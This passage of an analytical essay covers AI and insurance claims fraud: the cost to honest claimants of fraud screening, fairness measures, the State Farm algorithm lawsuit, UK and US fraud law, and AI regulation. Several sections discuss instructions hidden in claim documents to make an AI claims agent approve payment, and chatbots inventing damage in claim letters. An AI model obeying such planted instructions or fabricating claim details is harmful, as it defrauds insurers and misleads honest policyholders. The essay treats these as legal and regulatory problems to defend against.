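Photographs raise a similar problem because phone software alters ordinary pictures before the owner touches them. It routinely merges several exposures, sharpens edges and removes noise. Owners then crop out a child or brighten a dark corner. *AI-created images in insurance fraud and the impacts on clients, advisors* (Baluch, 2026) reports that insurers increasingly question whether claim photographs are real. Their suspicion is reasonable, but if few claim photographs are fake, most alarms will be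 false.

Honest claimants can also come under suspicion because they lack paperwork. People who pay a plumber in cash, buy furniture second-hand or inherit jewellery may have no receipts. Reluctance to provide original documents is one of the 13 red flags in the European car study, and a claimant who has no originals can seem reluctant to provide them.

Sometimes the insurer creates a red flag. The BMW owner had paid $33,700 for a car insured for $175,000, and claimed days before the policy was due to renew at a lower value. Both facts suggest a motive for fraud, but AFCA noted that the owner had first meant to insure the car for less and raised the value at IAG's insistence.

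A claimant who starts out honest but lets a chatbot write the claim is a harder case. *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters* (Hughes, 2026) calls on insurers and technology providers to respond to this use of AI. Karl Parr, a claims director at Axa, warns that AI-assisted claims could make fraud seem normal (Hughes, 2026, *Axa’s Parr warns AI-assisted claims risk normalising fraud*). If a homeowner asks for a stronger letter and the model invents a ruined cabinet, the claim contains a false statement that the homeowner may not have noticed. An insurer that asks about the cabinet before alleging fraud gives the homeowner a chance to correct the claim.

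### The burden of a higher standard of proof

Insurers can respond to gaming by demanding stronger evidence from everyone. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure what this costs people who deserve a favourable decision. They call it the social burden of a decision rule *f*:

B(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) | y = 1 ]

Here *y* = 1 means the person deserves to be accepted, and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing the evidence from *x* to *x′*. The minimum is over every *x′* that the rule accepts. The social burden is the average, among deserving people, of the minimum cost of being accepted.

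In the earlier example of a score for a sudden leak, claims with a true score of at least 60 deserve payment. Suppose each extra point costs $10 of effort and honest claimants' scores are spread evenly from 60 to 100. With a pass mark of 60, honest claimants need no extra effort. If the insurer raises the pass mark to 75 to keep out exaggerated claims, 37.5% of honest claimants need an average of 7.5 extra points each, and the social burden is about $28 per honest claimant, rising to $50 at a pass mark of 80.

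Milli and colleagues compare decision rules with the one that would be best if nobody gamed the system. They prove that, in their model, any rule that is more accurate than this one when people do game it also imposes a higher social burden. The main assumption is that looking better always takes some effort or money, while looking worse takes none.

They recommend a standard between the one that ignores gaming and the one that resists it best, depending on how much the burden matters. They also suggest raising the standard gradually, since people need time to learn how to game a new rule, and no longer requiring evidence that burdens people heavily but barely improves accuracy. An insurer could apply that last suggestion by asking for original image files only when the photographs affect the decision.

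*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) describes a way to train a classifier with a penalty for the social harm it causes, so that the developer can set the compromise by choosing how much accuracy to give up. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) simulates two groups, one with 40% of its members qualified and the other with 60%, and finds that adjusted decision rules greatly reduce both unfairness and manipulation with a small loss to the decision-maker. Neither paper specifies how much weight an insurer should give its customers' time.

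### When proof costs some people more

The burden is also uneven. Milli and colleagues describe two ways a group can be at a disadvantage. Its honest members may start with lower scores, as when an employer takes grammatical mistakes as a sign of carelessness and a good applicant is not a native speaker. They may also have to pay more for the same improvement in score. If proof costs one group κ times as much as another and the groups are otherwise alike, the gap between their burdens is (κ − 1) times the lower burden. With κ = 2, raising the pass mark from 75 to 80 in the leak example would widen the gap from $28 to $50.

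American credit scores show the first kind of disadvantage. In a sample of 301,536 scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. A lender that raises its threshold to resist gaming therefore burdens reliable Black borrowers more than reliable white ones. The difference in scores comes from real data, but Milli and colleagues had to assume how hard it is to raise a score, so the size of the burden is hypothetical.

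In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) study an institution that must apply one rule to everyone when one group can improve its evidence more easily than another. They find that the institution's best rule wrongly accepts some members of the advantaged group and wrongly rejects some members of the other.

Suppose the leak claim is worth $150. Claimants without a writing tool pay $10 a point, so they will add at most 15 points. Claimants with the tool pay $5 a point, so they will add at most 30. The insurer can't tell who has the tool.

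| Pass mark | Undeserving claims paid (with the tool) | Honest claims not paid (without the tool) |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | True scores from 45 to 60 | None |
| 80 | True scores from 50 to 60 | True scores from 60 to 65 |
| 90 | None | True scores from 60 to 75 |

No single pass mark is right for both groups. An insurer that worries mainly about fraud will move the mark towards 90, and the people it turns away will be honest claimants who wrote their own letters.

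Hu and colleagues find cases in which subsidizing the disadvantaged group leaves both groups worse off. The leak example can produce one. Suppose the insurer starts with a pass mark of 75 and then gives everyone the writing tool. All claimants can now add 30 points, so the insurer raises the pass mark to 90 and decides every claim correctly. An honest claimant with a true score of 80, who used to get paid without any effort, now has to spend $50. One with a true score of 70 who previously lacked the tool used to spend $50 and now spends $100. No honest claimant gains and most lose, while the insurer gets all the benefit.

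Hu and colleagues add that in many such cases everyone would have preferred that nobody could improve their evidence. This supports insurers' use of evidence that claimants can't improve, such as a record signed by the plumber's own software, provided that honest people can get it cheaply.

### Equal hit rates or equal risk for honest people

Insurers can also choose to treat groups differently to minimise costs. Dionne and colleagues repeated their calculation for two groups of drivers: those with only third-party cover, which pays for damage to other people's property, and those who also had cover for damage to their own cars. Both groups excluded drivers whose cars seemed too expensive for their incomes.

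| Drivers | Fraudulent share of claims | Claims investigated | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With damage cover | 5.83% | 6.44% | 62.10% |
| Third-party cover only | 10.01% | 15.84% | 69.52% |

The figures in the second row can't all be right. A hit rate of 69.52% on 15.84% of claims would mean that investigators found fraud in 11.0% of all claims, but only 10.01% were fraudulent. Taken at face value, the table implies that the insurer would investigate 2.6% of honest drivers with damage cover and 5.4% of honest drivers with third-party cover. Honest drivers in the second group would be about twice as likely to be investigated because other people in that group cheat more often. The direction of this difference is more reliable than the exact figures, because under the model the insurer investigates more in groups with more fraud.

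Dionne and colleagues suggest that drivers with only third-party cover feel less discomfort about cheating. They also mention having less to lose as a possible explanation for such differences. Third-party cover is usually the cheapest kind, so the extra investigations probably fall more on people with little money.

Two measures of fairness lead to different conclusions about such a policy. One compares false-positive rates, the share of honest people in each group whom the insurer investigates, and the other compares hit rates, the share of investigations in each group that find fraud. Economists have used hit rates to test for racial bias in police searches of vehicles. If searches of one group find contraband less often, the police may be searching that group on weaker evidence.

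The measures conflict when fraud is more common in one group than in another. If the insurer investigated 67% of frauds and 4% of honest claims in both groups, honest drivers in each would be equally likely to be investigated. But the hit rate, the share of investigated claims that are fraudulent, would be 51% for drivers with damage cover and 65% for third-party drivers. An auditor who looked only at hit rates might conclude that the insurer was too lenient with third-party drivers. To equalise the hit rates, the insurer would have to investigate weaker cases among third-party drivers, stronger cases among drivers with damage cover, or both. Honest third-party drivers would then be more likely to be investigated than honest drivers with damage cover.

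The insurer could equalise both measures only by catching a smaller share of the frauds in the group with more fraud. In this example, it would catch 67% of frauds among drivers with damage cover and 37% among the others, which would mean deliberately ignoring good evidence. The policy that minimises the insurer's costs equalises neither measure.

The false-positive rate matters more than the hit rate to an honest claimant, who can't control how often other people cheat. Hit rates are easier to measure because the insurer already has the results of its investigations. To estimate false-positive rates, it also needs to know how many of the claims it didn't investigate were honest, which requires investigating a random sample of them. It must also know each claimant's group, and many insurers don't record their customers' race or first language.

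Hit rates can also mislead an insurer about who commits fraud. If it investigates one group twice as often, it will find more fraud there even if both groups cheat equally. A fraud score trained on those results will then recommend investigating that group more.

### Evidence of unequal scrutiny

Two Black homeowners in Illinois filed the best-known American case, *Huskey v. State Farm*, in December 2022. They allege that the insurer's algorithms subject Black customers' claims to extra scrutiny. *State Farm Algorithm Bias Lawsuit*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, cites a 2021 survey of 648 white and 151 Black State Farm customers in six Midwestern states. Among those surveyed, white homeowners were almost a third more likely to have their claims processed within a month, and Black homeowners were 39% more likely to have to submit extra paperwork.

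The percentages for Black homeowners come from 151 respondents, so sampling error alone could move each one by up to about 8 points either way. The survey also records what customers experienced, but not why. Adjusters, the type of damage or the size of the claims could have produced the same differences without any algorithm.

Comparing one plaintiff's claim with a neighbour's controls for some of this. A storm in March 2022 damaged a row of four connected townhouses, and the plaintiff, Riian Wynn, and a white neighbour filed claims on the same day for similar damage. Wynn's claim allegedly took about three months longer and involved more requests for documents, estimates and inspections. The comparison is a good one, but it covers only one pair of claims.

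State Farm asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs had merely asserted that it used unspecified algorithms. Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) reports that the judge found a plausible connection between the insurer's policy and the disparities but dismissed some of the claims. Sampen's *Claims-handling Discrimination May Trigger FHA Liability* (2023) reports that the case survived under one section of the federal Fair Housing Act. At that stage, a judge considers only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case.

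Progress since then has been slow. In February 2024 a judge told the two sides to work out which AI tools were at issue, because they and the court were confused about it (Mealey's, *Judge Clarifies Discovery Scope After Confusion About AI Insurance Tools*, 2024). In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and denied most of the plaintiffs' request for more evidence (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Notification of Docket Entry*, 2025). The two sides were still exchanging evidence in February 2026 (Haska and Younas, *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, 2023). More than three years after the case began, the public record still didn't establish whether software had caused any of the delays. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Mahon Scoles, 2026) examines the wider worry that companies can withhold such tools from the people who sue them.

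Public benefit systems provide better data, though their powers differ from those of insurers. In November 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis of a model that Sweden's social insurance agency used to flag claims by parents who stay home with sick children. The model wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a degree more often than others. The data included people the agency had picked at random, so the journalists could compare how likely honest claimants in different groups were to be flagged, which the State Farm survey can't do. The data dated from 2017, and the agency defended the system as lawful.

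From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS that compared claimants' records with employers' and treated many discrepancies as fraud. The software sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and counted a failure to reply against them. Penalties reached four times the disputed benefits, and the state took money from wages and tax refunds. When the agency reviewed the cases, it found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by software alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 findings in which a person had taken some part. The state later agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

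MiDAS relied on crude matching rules, and a modern fraud score would probably do better. The 44% figure is more worrying for insurers because many of them rely on human review as their main protection against wrongful refusals.

### What undetected fraud costs honest customers

Insurers reply that honest customers also pay for fraud that nobody catches. Admiral says many people don't realise how exaggerated claims affect honest customers. The chief executive of Sprout.AI, which sells claims software, told Health & Protection that fraud raises premiums. Sprout.AI has an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound if competition makes insurers pass on what they save by catching fraud.

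In the European car study, investigating under the best rule saves about €9 a year per policyholder, while each policyholder has a 0.8% chance per year of being investigated despite being honest. Roughly, policyholders as a group benefit overall if the average harm to an honest person from an investigation is equivalent to losing less than about €1,100. A few telephone calls and a week's delay do much less harm than that, but a wrongful refusal and a lost mortgage do much more.

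The result depends heavily on how common fraud is. If only 2% of claims were fraudulent and the insurer kept the same cutoff, the saving would fall to about €0.55 per policyholder. Investigations would then be worthwhile only if they cost honest people less than about €63 each, and an afternoon spent collecting documents could cost them that much.

The average also doesn't show who is harmed. Everyone shares the lower premiums, but wrongful suspicion falls on a few people, who are more likely to have informal paperwork or to be claiming in a second language.

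An insurer could include these costs when choosing its cutoff. If *p* is the probability that a claim is fraudulent, *t* the payment, *c* the cost of an investigation and *h* the harm to an honest claimant, an investigation is worthwhile, leaving deterrence aside, when

pt > c + (1 − p)h

which means that *p* must exceed (c + h)/(t + h). With the €280 investigation and the €1,284 payment, the cutoff is 22% if *h* is zero. It rises to 32% if a wrongful investigation costs the claimant €200, and to 44% if it costs €500. The insurer would pay more fraudulent claims as a result. It could recover some of that loss by making investigations quicker and less unpleasant, which lowers *h*.

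### Reasons, deadlines and compensation

The cheapest remedy is to tell claimants what the insurer doubts. The woman who retyped her quotes could answer Protector because she knew what the problem was. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6065086*, a customer complained that UKI had sent his details to fraud prevention agencies before he could respond to its evidence. The ombudsman's investigator backed UKI, but an insurer could avoid this dispute by waiting for the customer's response before sharing his details.

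Explaining why a claim was flagged can also help fraudsters. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers who saw the software's replies did far better than those who saw nothing. An insurer can limit this risk by naming the doubtful fact or document without revealing the score, the cutoff or the other flags. If the insurer writes, "We could not confirm this invoice with the plumber," an honest homeowner knows what to do next, while a forger learns mainly that the insurer checks invoices with plumbers.

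A quick appeal needs someone new to review the original evidence, and often one more check. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5828966*, a customer claimed for a kitchen ceiling in November 2024, and the insurer, Liberty, concluded from photographs and an inspection that nobody had done the replacement listed on the invoice. The ombudsman found Liberty's doubts reasonable. Liberty offered to test a sample of the ceiling to find its age only after the complaint reached the ombudsman service. The final decision, about a year after the claim, was that Liberty should carry out the test if the customer agreed. Insurers could settle many disputes within weeks, whichever side was right, by offering such a test at the start.

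Deadlines would help in the same way, but they have to bind the insurer as well as the claimant. Michigan's system imposed them on claimants and treated a missed message as guilt. A better rule might give the insurer 30 days to confirm its suspicion or pay, and pause the deadline while the insurer waits for a relevant document from the claimant. The pause would prevent a fraudster from forcing payment by staying silent until the deadline passed, but an insurer could exploit it by asking for one document after another. The rule would therefore also have to require the insurer to make all its requests at once unless something new came up.

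Compensation is modest and uneven. Protector had to pay £500, remove any fraud markers and reconsider the claim, with 8% interest on costs the customer had already paid. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6053870*, also from 2026, the ombudsman found that the insurer Acasta had relied on mostly circumstantial evidence, although the other driver's insurer had paid in full. The ombudsman required Acasta only to continue assessing the claim. Awards of this size give insurers little reason to be careful. If one in 20 wrongly accused customers complains and wins £500, a wrongful accusation costs the insurer an average of £25 in compensation.

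Automatic compensation would have a larger effect. Suppose the European insurer paid €100 to every claimant it investigated and cleared. At 8% fraud, this would cost €1.8 million, less than a tenth of the €21 million that the investigations save. It would also give the insurer a financial reason to raise its cutoff from 22% to about 27%. At 2% fraud, the payments would exceed the savings unless the insurer investigated more selectively.

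Such a payment resembles the bonus for honest claimants that Bourgeon and Picard recommend for insurers that can commit to a set number of investigations. Some people might make a genuine claim look suspicious to collect €100, though few would risk a refusal for that. A more serious weakness is that an insurer could avoid the payment by never formally clearing anyone, so the payment would have to be due whenever the insurer pays the claim or the deadline passes without proof of fraud.

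## What the law asks of claimants and insurers

In the United Kingdom, whether an insurer may refuse a claim because of a forged receipt or a hidden instruction depends mainly on whether the lie changes what the insurer owes. A typical American home policy is harsher. The policyholder can lose all cover for the loss by deliberately lying about anything that matters to the insurer's inquiries. Judges developed both sets of rules for lies told to people, and no published ruling appears to apply either to an insurance document written to deceive software.

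### Fraudulent claims in the UK

Under section 12 of the UK's Insurance Act 2015, an insurer doesn't have to pay a fraudulent claim and can recover anything it has already paid on it. The insurer can also end the policy from the date of the fraudulent act, refuse to cover later losses and keep the premium, but it must still pay for genuine losses from before that date. In a publication also titled *Insurance Act 2015*, the law firm Keoghs expected the section to change very little, because most policies already had fraud clauses.

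If part of a claim is dishonest, the insurer can refuse all of it. In *Galloway v Guardian Royal Exchange*, a burglary victim with genuine losses of about £16,000 added a £2,000 computer that had never existed, and lost the whole claim. For the homeowner who padded the floor bill by $500, the detection rate needed to deter fraud falls from 99% to 22% when the whole claim is at risk.

The Act leaves the meaning of "fraudulent claim" to the courts. Clyde & Co's *Fraudulent Devices* (2016) lists three possible kinds: a wholly invented claim, a claim that exaggerates a genuine loss, and a valid claim that the policyholder supports with a lie. The Supreme Court excluded the third kind from the definition in *Versloot Dredging v HDI Gerling* (2016).

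A ship's engine room flooded, and the owners claimed about €3.2 million from their insurers. Their manager told the insurers whether an alarm had sounded, but this account was essentially speculation, according to Brick Court Chambers (2016). According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, the lie was meant to strengthen the claim, speed up payment and draw attention away from defects in the ship. A peril of the sea had caused the loss, so the insurers owed the money whether or not the alarm had sounded. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal still let them refuse to pay because of the lie, but the Supreme Court reversed this by four to one.

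Lord Sumption, who gave the lead judgment, called such a statement a "collateral lie". The test is whether the insurer would have owed the same amount if the statement had been true. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* explains that a court applies this test to the facts as it eventually finds them, not to what the insurer knew when it heard the lie. According to Mondaq's *What Constitutes a Fraudulent Insurance Claim Under the Insurance Act 2015*, the reasoning is that the right to payment arises when the loss happens, so a collateral lie gains the policyholder nothing that the insurer didn't already owe.

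Lord Mance dissented. The Lloyd's Market Association notes that he had supported the stricter rule as a Court of Appeal judge. He thought abolishing it would let people with doubtful claims lie at very little risk. The majority's answer works best when a court establishes what happened. Nobody does that for a $250 claim that software pays in five minutes, so Lord Mance's objection is stronger for small automated claims than for a claim over a ship.

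Insurers could try to restore the old rule by contract. *Insurance*, a note from the law firm CMS, suggests clauses that deny cover for any lie in support of a claim, but warns that policyholders could challenge them as unreasonable. Consumers could also rely on section 15 of the Act, which cancels terms that leave them worse off than the Act's own provisions on fraudulent claims. An insurer might reply that the Act never defined fraud, so a wider definition doesn't conflict with it. That point seems to be unsettled.

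### American fraud clauses

The "concealment or fraud" clause in the standard American homeowners policy withdraws cover if an insured person, before or after a loss, intentionally conceals or misrepresents a material fact, engages in fraudulent conduct or makes false statements relating to the insurance. Its effect depends mostly on what courts mean by "material".

In *Claflin v. Commonwealth Insurance* (1884), a merchant lied under oath about how he had bought the goods that later burned. He apparently lied to protect his credit, not to cheat the insurers, but the US Supreme Court held that he lost the insurance anyway. New Jersey's Supreme Court gave a modern version of the materiality test in *Longobardi v. Chubb* (1990). A lie is material if a reasonable insurer would have thought the subject relevant and important when deciding what to do next. The insurer doesn't have to show that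 the truth would have defeated the claim.

The manager's lie about the alarm in *Versloot* turned out to be irrelevant to the claim, but it would probably have been material in New Jersey, because the insurers were still investigating the flood when he told it. State laws vary, however. In Texas, a false statement in a proof of loss defeats the claim only if it was fraudulent, concerned a fact material to the insurer's liability, and caused the insurer to lose a valid defence. The Texas rule is closer to the British position, and perhaps even more favourable to claimants.

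The two approaches differ in how strongly they deter people with honest claims from forging documents. The homeowner in the earlier example has a valid $1,750 claim and forges a receipt to remove a 10% risk of wrongful refusal. If discovery costs the homeowner the whole claim, the homeowner gains from forging only when the insurer detects fewer than 10% of such receipts. Under *Versloot*, the insurer still owes the $1,750 after discovering the forgery, so the homeowner gains at any detection rate, leaving aside the effort, the delay and the discomfort of lying.

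### Four manipulated documents

The table applies these rules to four documents that a claims agent might receive. The UK column is for a policy without a special clause on collateral lies, and the American column is for a policy with the standard clause in a state that follows a test like New Jersey's.

| Document | UK | United States | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged receipt showing the true price of a genuine loss | Insurer must pay | Insurer can probably refuse | Settled in the UK, varies by state in the US |
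| True claim with a hidden instruction to approve it | Insurer probably must pay | Insurer has a good argument for refusing | Inference in both |
| True account embellished by a chatbot | Insurer must pay unless the policyholder dishonestly claimed too much | Insurer must pay unless the policyholder meant to mislead it about something material | Main rules settled, their use here is inference |
| Instruction planted by a repairer without the policyholder's knowledge | Insurer must pay the true amount | Probably the same, unless the repairer was acting for the policyholder | Mostly inference |

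The forged receipt is the clearest case in the UK, but the law protects the homeowner only if everything that affects the payment is true. If the floor cost $2,000 and the receipt shows $2,500, the homeowner has exaggerated the claim and can lose all of it. The homeowner also has to prove the loss by other means, and a judge who knows about the forgery may not believe the rest of the evidence. Pring (2016) likewise distinguishes inflated claims from valid ones that the policyholder has merely embellished. In New Jersey, an insurer would want to know what the floor cost and whether the shop had issued the receipt, so the forgery would very likely be material.

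A hidden instruction to approve a claim is harder to classify. It makes no statement about the leak, so a British court might not regard it as a lie. If it did, the reasoning in *Versloot* would still protect a valid claim, because the insurer owed the money with or without the instruction. That reasoning does not protect the homeowner who hides a sentence to make months of dripping look like a sudden leak, because the insurer owed nothing.

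Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a person can commit fraud by making a false representation to a system that responds without human intervention. A bare command to the system to approve a claim may not be a representation, but a court could find that someone who sends a plumber's report implies that it contains only what the plumber wrote.

An American insurer has more arguments available. It could argue that the claimant concealed part of the document from every human reader and that any reasonable insurer would want to know about it. It could also rely on the words "fraudulent conduct", which don't require a false statement. The claimant's best reply is that the instruction concealed no fact about the loss. The Connecticut judge who penalised a plaintiff for hiding instructions in a court filing was protecting the court's own proceedings, so that ruling offers little guidance on insurance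 contracts.

When a chatbot helps write a claim, the main question is what the policyholder knew. The House of Lords held in *Derry v Peek* (1889) that fraud requires a false statement made knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly as to whether it is true, so carelessness isn't enough. A homeowner who asks for a stronger letter, skims it and misses an invented cabinet has probably been careless, but one who notices the cabinet and sends the letter anyway has committed fraud. If the homeowner deliberately doesn't read the letter before sending it, an insurer could reasonably call that reckless.

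Flowery language in a claim shouldn't matter if the amounts and events are accurate. British judges also make some allowance for haggling. In *Orakpo v Barclays*, Lord Justice Hoffmann warned against inferring fraud from a high opening figure when the insurer can judge the value just as well as the policyholder. Claiming for a cabinet that never existed is different, because the insurer wasn't there and can't easily tell.

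The American clause is a problem for chatbot users because it mentions "false statements" without repeating the word "intentionally". A Florida appeals court held in *Gracia v. Security First* (2022) that the insurer must still show intent to mislead when the policyholder makes the statement after the loss. But a policyholder who swears to a proof of loss drafted by a chatbot will find it harder to claim not to have known what was in it.

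The planted instruction differs because the policyholder did nothing wrong. Section 12 of the *Insurance Act 2015* applies when "the insured" makes a fraudulent claim. According to the government's notes to the Act, it doesn't cover fraud by a third party, such as a false claim against someone with liability insurance. It is fairly safe to infer that the same principle applies to a repairer. The insurer would then owe the true cost of the repair and could pursue the repairer for anything it had paid above that.

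A policyholder who let the repairer handle the claim may be responsible for the repairer's fraud. In *Mezadieu v. SafePoint* (2021), a Florida appeals court held a homeowner responsible for false statements in a repair estimate that someone acting for her had submitted. British law also makes people answerable for some frauds by their agents. A plumber who only writes a report is not normally the homeowner's agent, but a contractor with authority to submit and negotiate the claim may be. The insurer has to prove fraud, so it would need evidence of who added the hidden text. The repairer's own copy of the file could settle that, so the insurer has good reason to ask for it before accusing the homeowner.

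### Good faith and prompt payment

Insurers also have legal duties when they suspect a claim. Since 2017, British insurance contracts have included an implied term that the insurer will pay within a reasonable time, which includes time to investigate. An insurer doesn't break this term merely by withholding payment while it has reasonable grounds for disputing the claim. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British insurers' conduct, requires them to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably.

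Most American states have adopted some version of a model law that treats refusing a claim without a reasonable investigation as an unfair practice. Policyholders in many states can also sue for bad faith and win more than the policy would have paid. A leading case, *Gruenberg v. Aetna* (1973), arose from a false suspicion of fraud. The owner of a burned-out bar faced arson charges and declined to answer the insurers' questions until the charges were resolved. The insurers refused his claim, and a magistrate later dismissed the charges. California's Supreme Court allowed him to sue for damages beyond the policy.

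Under California's claims regulations, an insurer normally has 40 days after receiving proof of a claim to accept or deny it, but it gets 80 days if it has a reasonable basis for suspecting fraud, supported by specific information that the state's regulator can review. An invoice number that the plumber doesn't recognise would count as specific information. No court seems to have decided whether an unexplained fraud score from a program would also count, but it probably wouldn't.

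### When the software was deceived

If a claims agent pays a claim because of a hidden passage, Section 12 lets a British insurer recover the money from a fraudulent policyholder. Carelessness does not prevent an insurer from recovering a mistaken payment. This rule goes back to *Kelly v Solari* (1841), in which an insurer had paid on a life policy after forgetting that it had lapsed. An insurer that never tested its software could rely on the same rule.

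Insurers can reopen some settlements even if they suspected fraud when they agreed to them. Zurich suspected that an injured worker, Colin Hayward, was exaggerating, but still settled his claim for about £135,000. Neighbours later came forward, and a judge valued the claim at £14,720. In *Hayward v Zurich* (2016), the Supreme Court let Zurich set the settlement aside because Hayward's lies had influenced it, even though it hadn't fully believed them. A fraudster therefore can't avoid repayment just by pointing out that the insurer's software had flagged the claim.

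An insurer has a harder time recovering money that has gone to someone innocent. In *City of Hope v. Superior Court* (1992), a California appeals court held that a hospital could keep an insurer's mistaken payment because the patient owed the hospital the money and the hospital didn't know about the mistake. If a homeowner hides an instruction in a plumber's report and the insurer pays the flooring company directly, the flooring company could rely on the same rule, but a repairer who planted the instruction could not. Even when an insurer has the right to sue, it is unlikely to recover much from a fraud ring that has closed its bank account.

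Hidden text can also cause a wrongful refusal, for instance when a repairer adds it to punish a customer or when an instruction meant for another program confuses the agent. The insurer still has to pay what the policy covers, and it can hardly blame software that it chose and put in charge of the claim. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), where the airline denied responsibility for wrong advice from its chatbot.

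The insurer might try to pass the loss on to its software supplier, but whether it can depends on the contract. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, told American regulators in August 2026 that the rights to test a supplier's system and to be told about important updates can be hard to obtain, according to minutes published by the NAIC (2026).

### State regulators' questions about AI

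The NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted it, according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The bulletin states that existing laws, including those on unfair claims practices, apply to decisions made with AI. It also states that insurers should keep a written programme for governing, testing and monitoring their AI systems. For predictive models, it mentions robustness alongside matters such as drift, a model's loss of accuracy as conditions change.

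Regulators have since developed a questionnaire to find out whether insurers follow the bulletin. They first called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, and now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) says that 12 states began a pilot in March, due to run through September. The working group planned to consider a final version at its autumn meeting. *NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026) lists that meeting for 14–17 November in Dallas.

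Version 5.0 of the draft, which the working group prepared for public comment in September, would require insurers to count the AI systems they use for claims and fraud detection, and to report generative models and agents separately from older statistical models. Insurers would also have to explain how they test the results of high-risk models, for example for accuracy, drift, declining performance, unfair discrimination and unfair trade practices. Another question covers a model's limits and guardrails.

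The examples don't include manipulated documents, and little in the form would prompt an insurer to mention them. One part names 24 kinds of data, from aerial photographs to voice analysis, but none covers the invoices and repair reports that claimants submit. The draft also defines an "adverse consumer outcome" as a decision that harms the consumer in breach of insurance rules. A payment to a fraudster doesn't meet that definition, so the form would cover it only if the amounts were large enough to affect the insurer's finances. The insurer sets its own criteria for which models are high-risk.

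In his presentation at the August meeting, Imsirovic put agents that route and pay claims among the systems needing the strictest control. He said that insurers should be able to show tested permissions, logs of every action and a way to stop or reverse the process. When he asks insurers about governance, they most consistently answer that a human is in the loop, but he mostly hears this in conversation and sees little documentation. He also cited work by the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England in which the number of servers able to execute payments for AI agents grew from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. Those servers are not specific to insurance.

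### European rules

In August 2025 the European insurance supervisor, EIOPA, published an Opinion on AI governance for national regulators (EIOPA, 2025). William Fry's *Integrating AI Systems* explains that the Opinion covers insurance systems outside the AI Act's strictest categories. Most claims software falls into this group. The Opinion calls for governance in proportion to the risk, including attention to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. But it only interprets existing insurance and data laws and adds no new rules (DLA Piper, 2025), so it can't create a separate duty to test for manipulated documents.

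In its response to the consultation, the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2025) suggested that EIOPA briefly consider generative AI in claims fraud detection and the problem of synthetic content. It also warned that systems for settling claims could have life-altering financial consequences for customers.

The EU AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. In insurance, these are systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. According to William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 exclude systems used solely for claims management. A health insurer could lose that exemption if it used fraud scores from its claims software to set renewal prices.

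Under a recital of the AI Act, systems "provided for by Union law" for detecting fraud in financial services should not count as high-risk. An insurer's private fraud score may not fit that wording, but it probably doesn't need the exemption, because claims fraud isn't on the Act's list of high-risk insurance uses. The Act sets lighter duties for systems outside the high-risk category. *The AI Act in the Insurance Sector*, published by the Austrian supervisor FMA, places chatbots in a "limited risk" group whose main obligation is disclosure.

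Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation changed the dates when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules for uses such as life and health insurance pricing now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Some later commentary, including the article by Mills, still gives August 2026 as the date.

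### Rights over automated decisions

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits, in Article 22, when a company can let software alone make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can do so, for example, when a contract requires it or the person has explicitly agreed. The rules are stricter for decisions that use health data. The person affected can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

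EU rules on automated decisions matter most to claimants when software refuses, reduces or flags a claim, since few people will object to a full payment. The rules also cover scores that an insurer buys from another company. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a supplier of fraud scores.

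The court went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the software used their data, and that handing over a formula isn't enough. If the company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. Insurers can therefore withhold some details to keep fraudsters from learning which warning signs they look for, but they can't refuse to explain the decision altogether. The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets companies automate more decisions but keeps people's rights to get an explanation, obtain human intervention and challenge the decision.

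### Testing for manipulated documents

None of these rules explicitly requires an insurer to test its claims software with forged invoices or hidden instructions. Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest. It requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their results, and mentions inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. A hidden passage in a plumber's report is such an input. But from December 2027, Article 15 will cover a health insurer's pricing model and not the agent that pays its claims, because claims management is outside the high-risk category.

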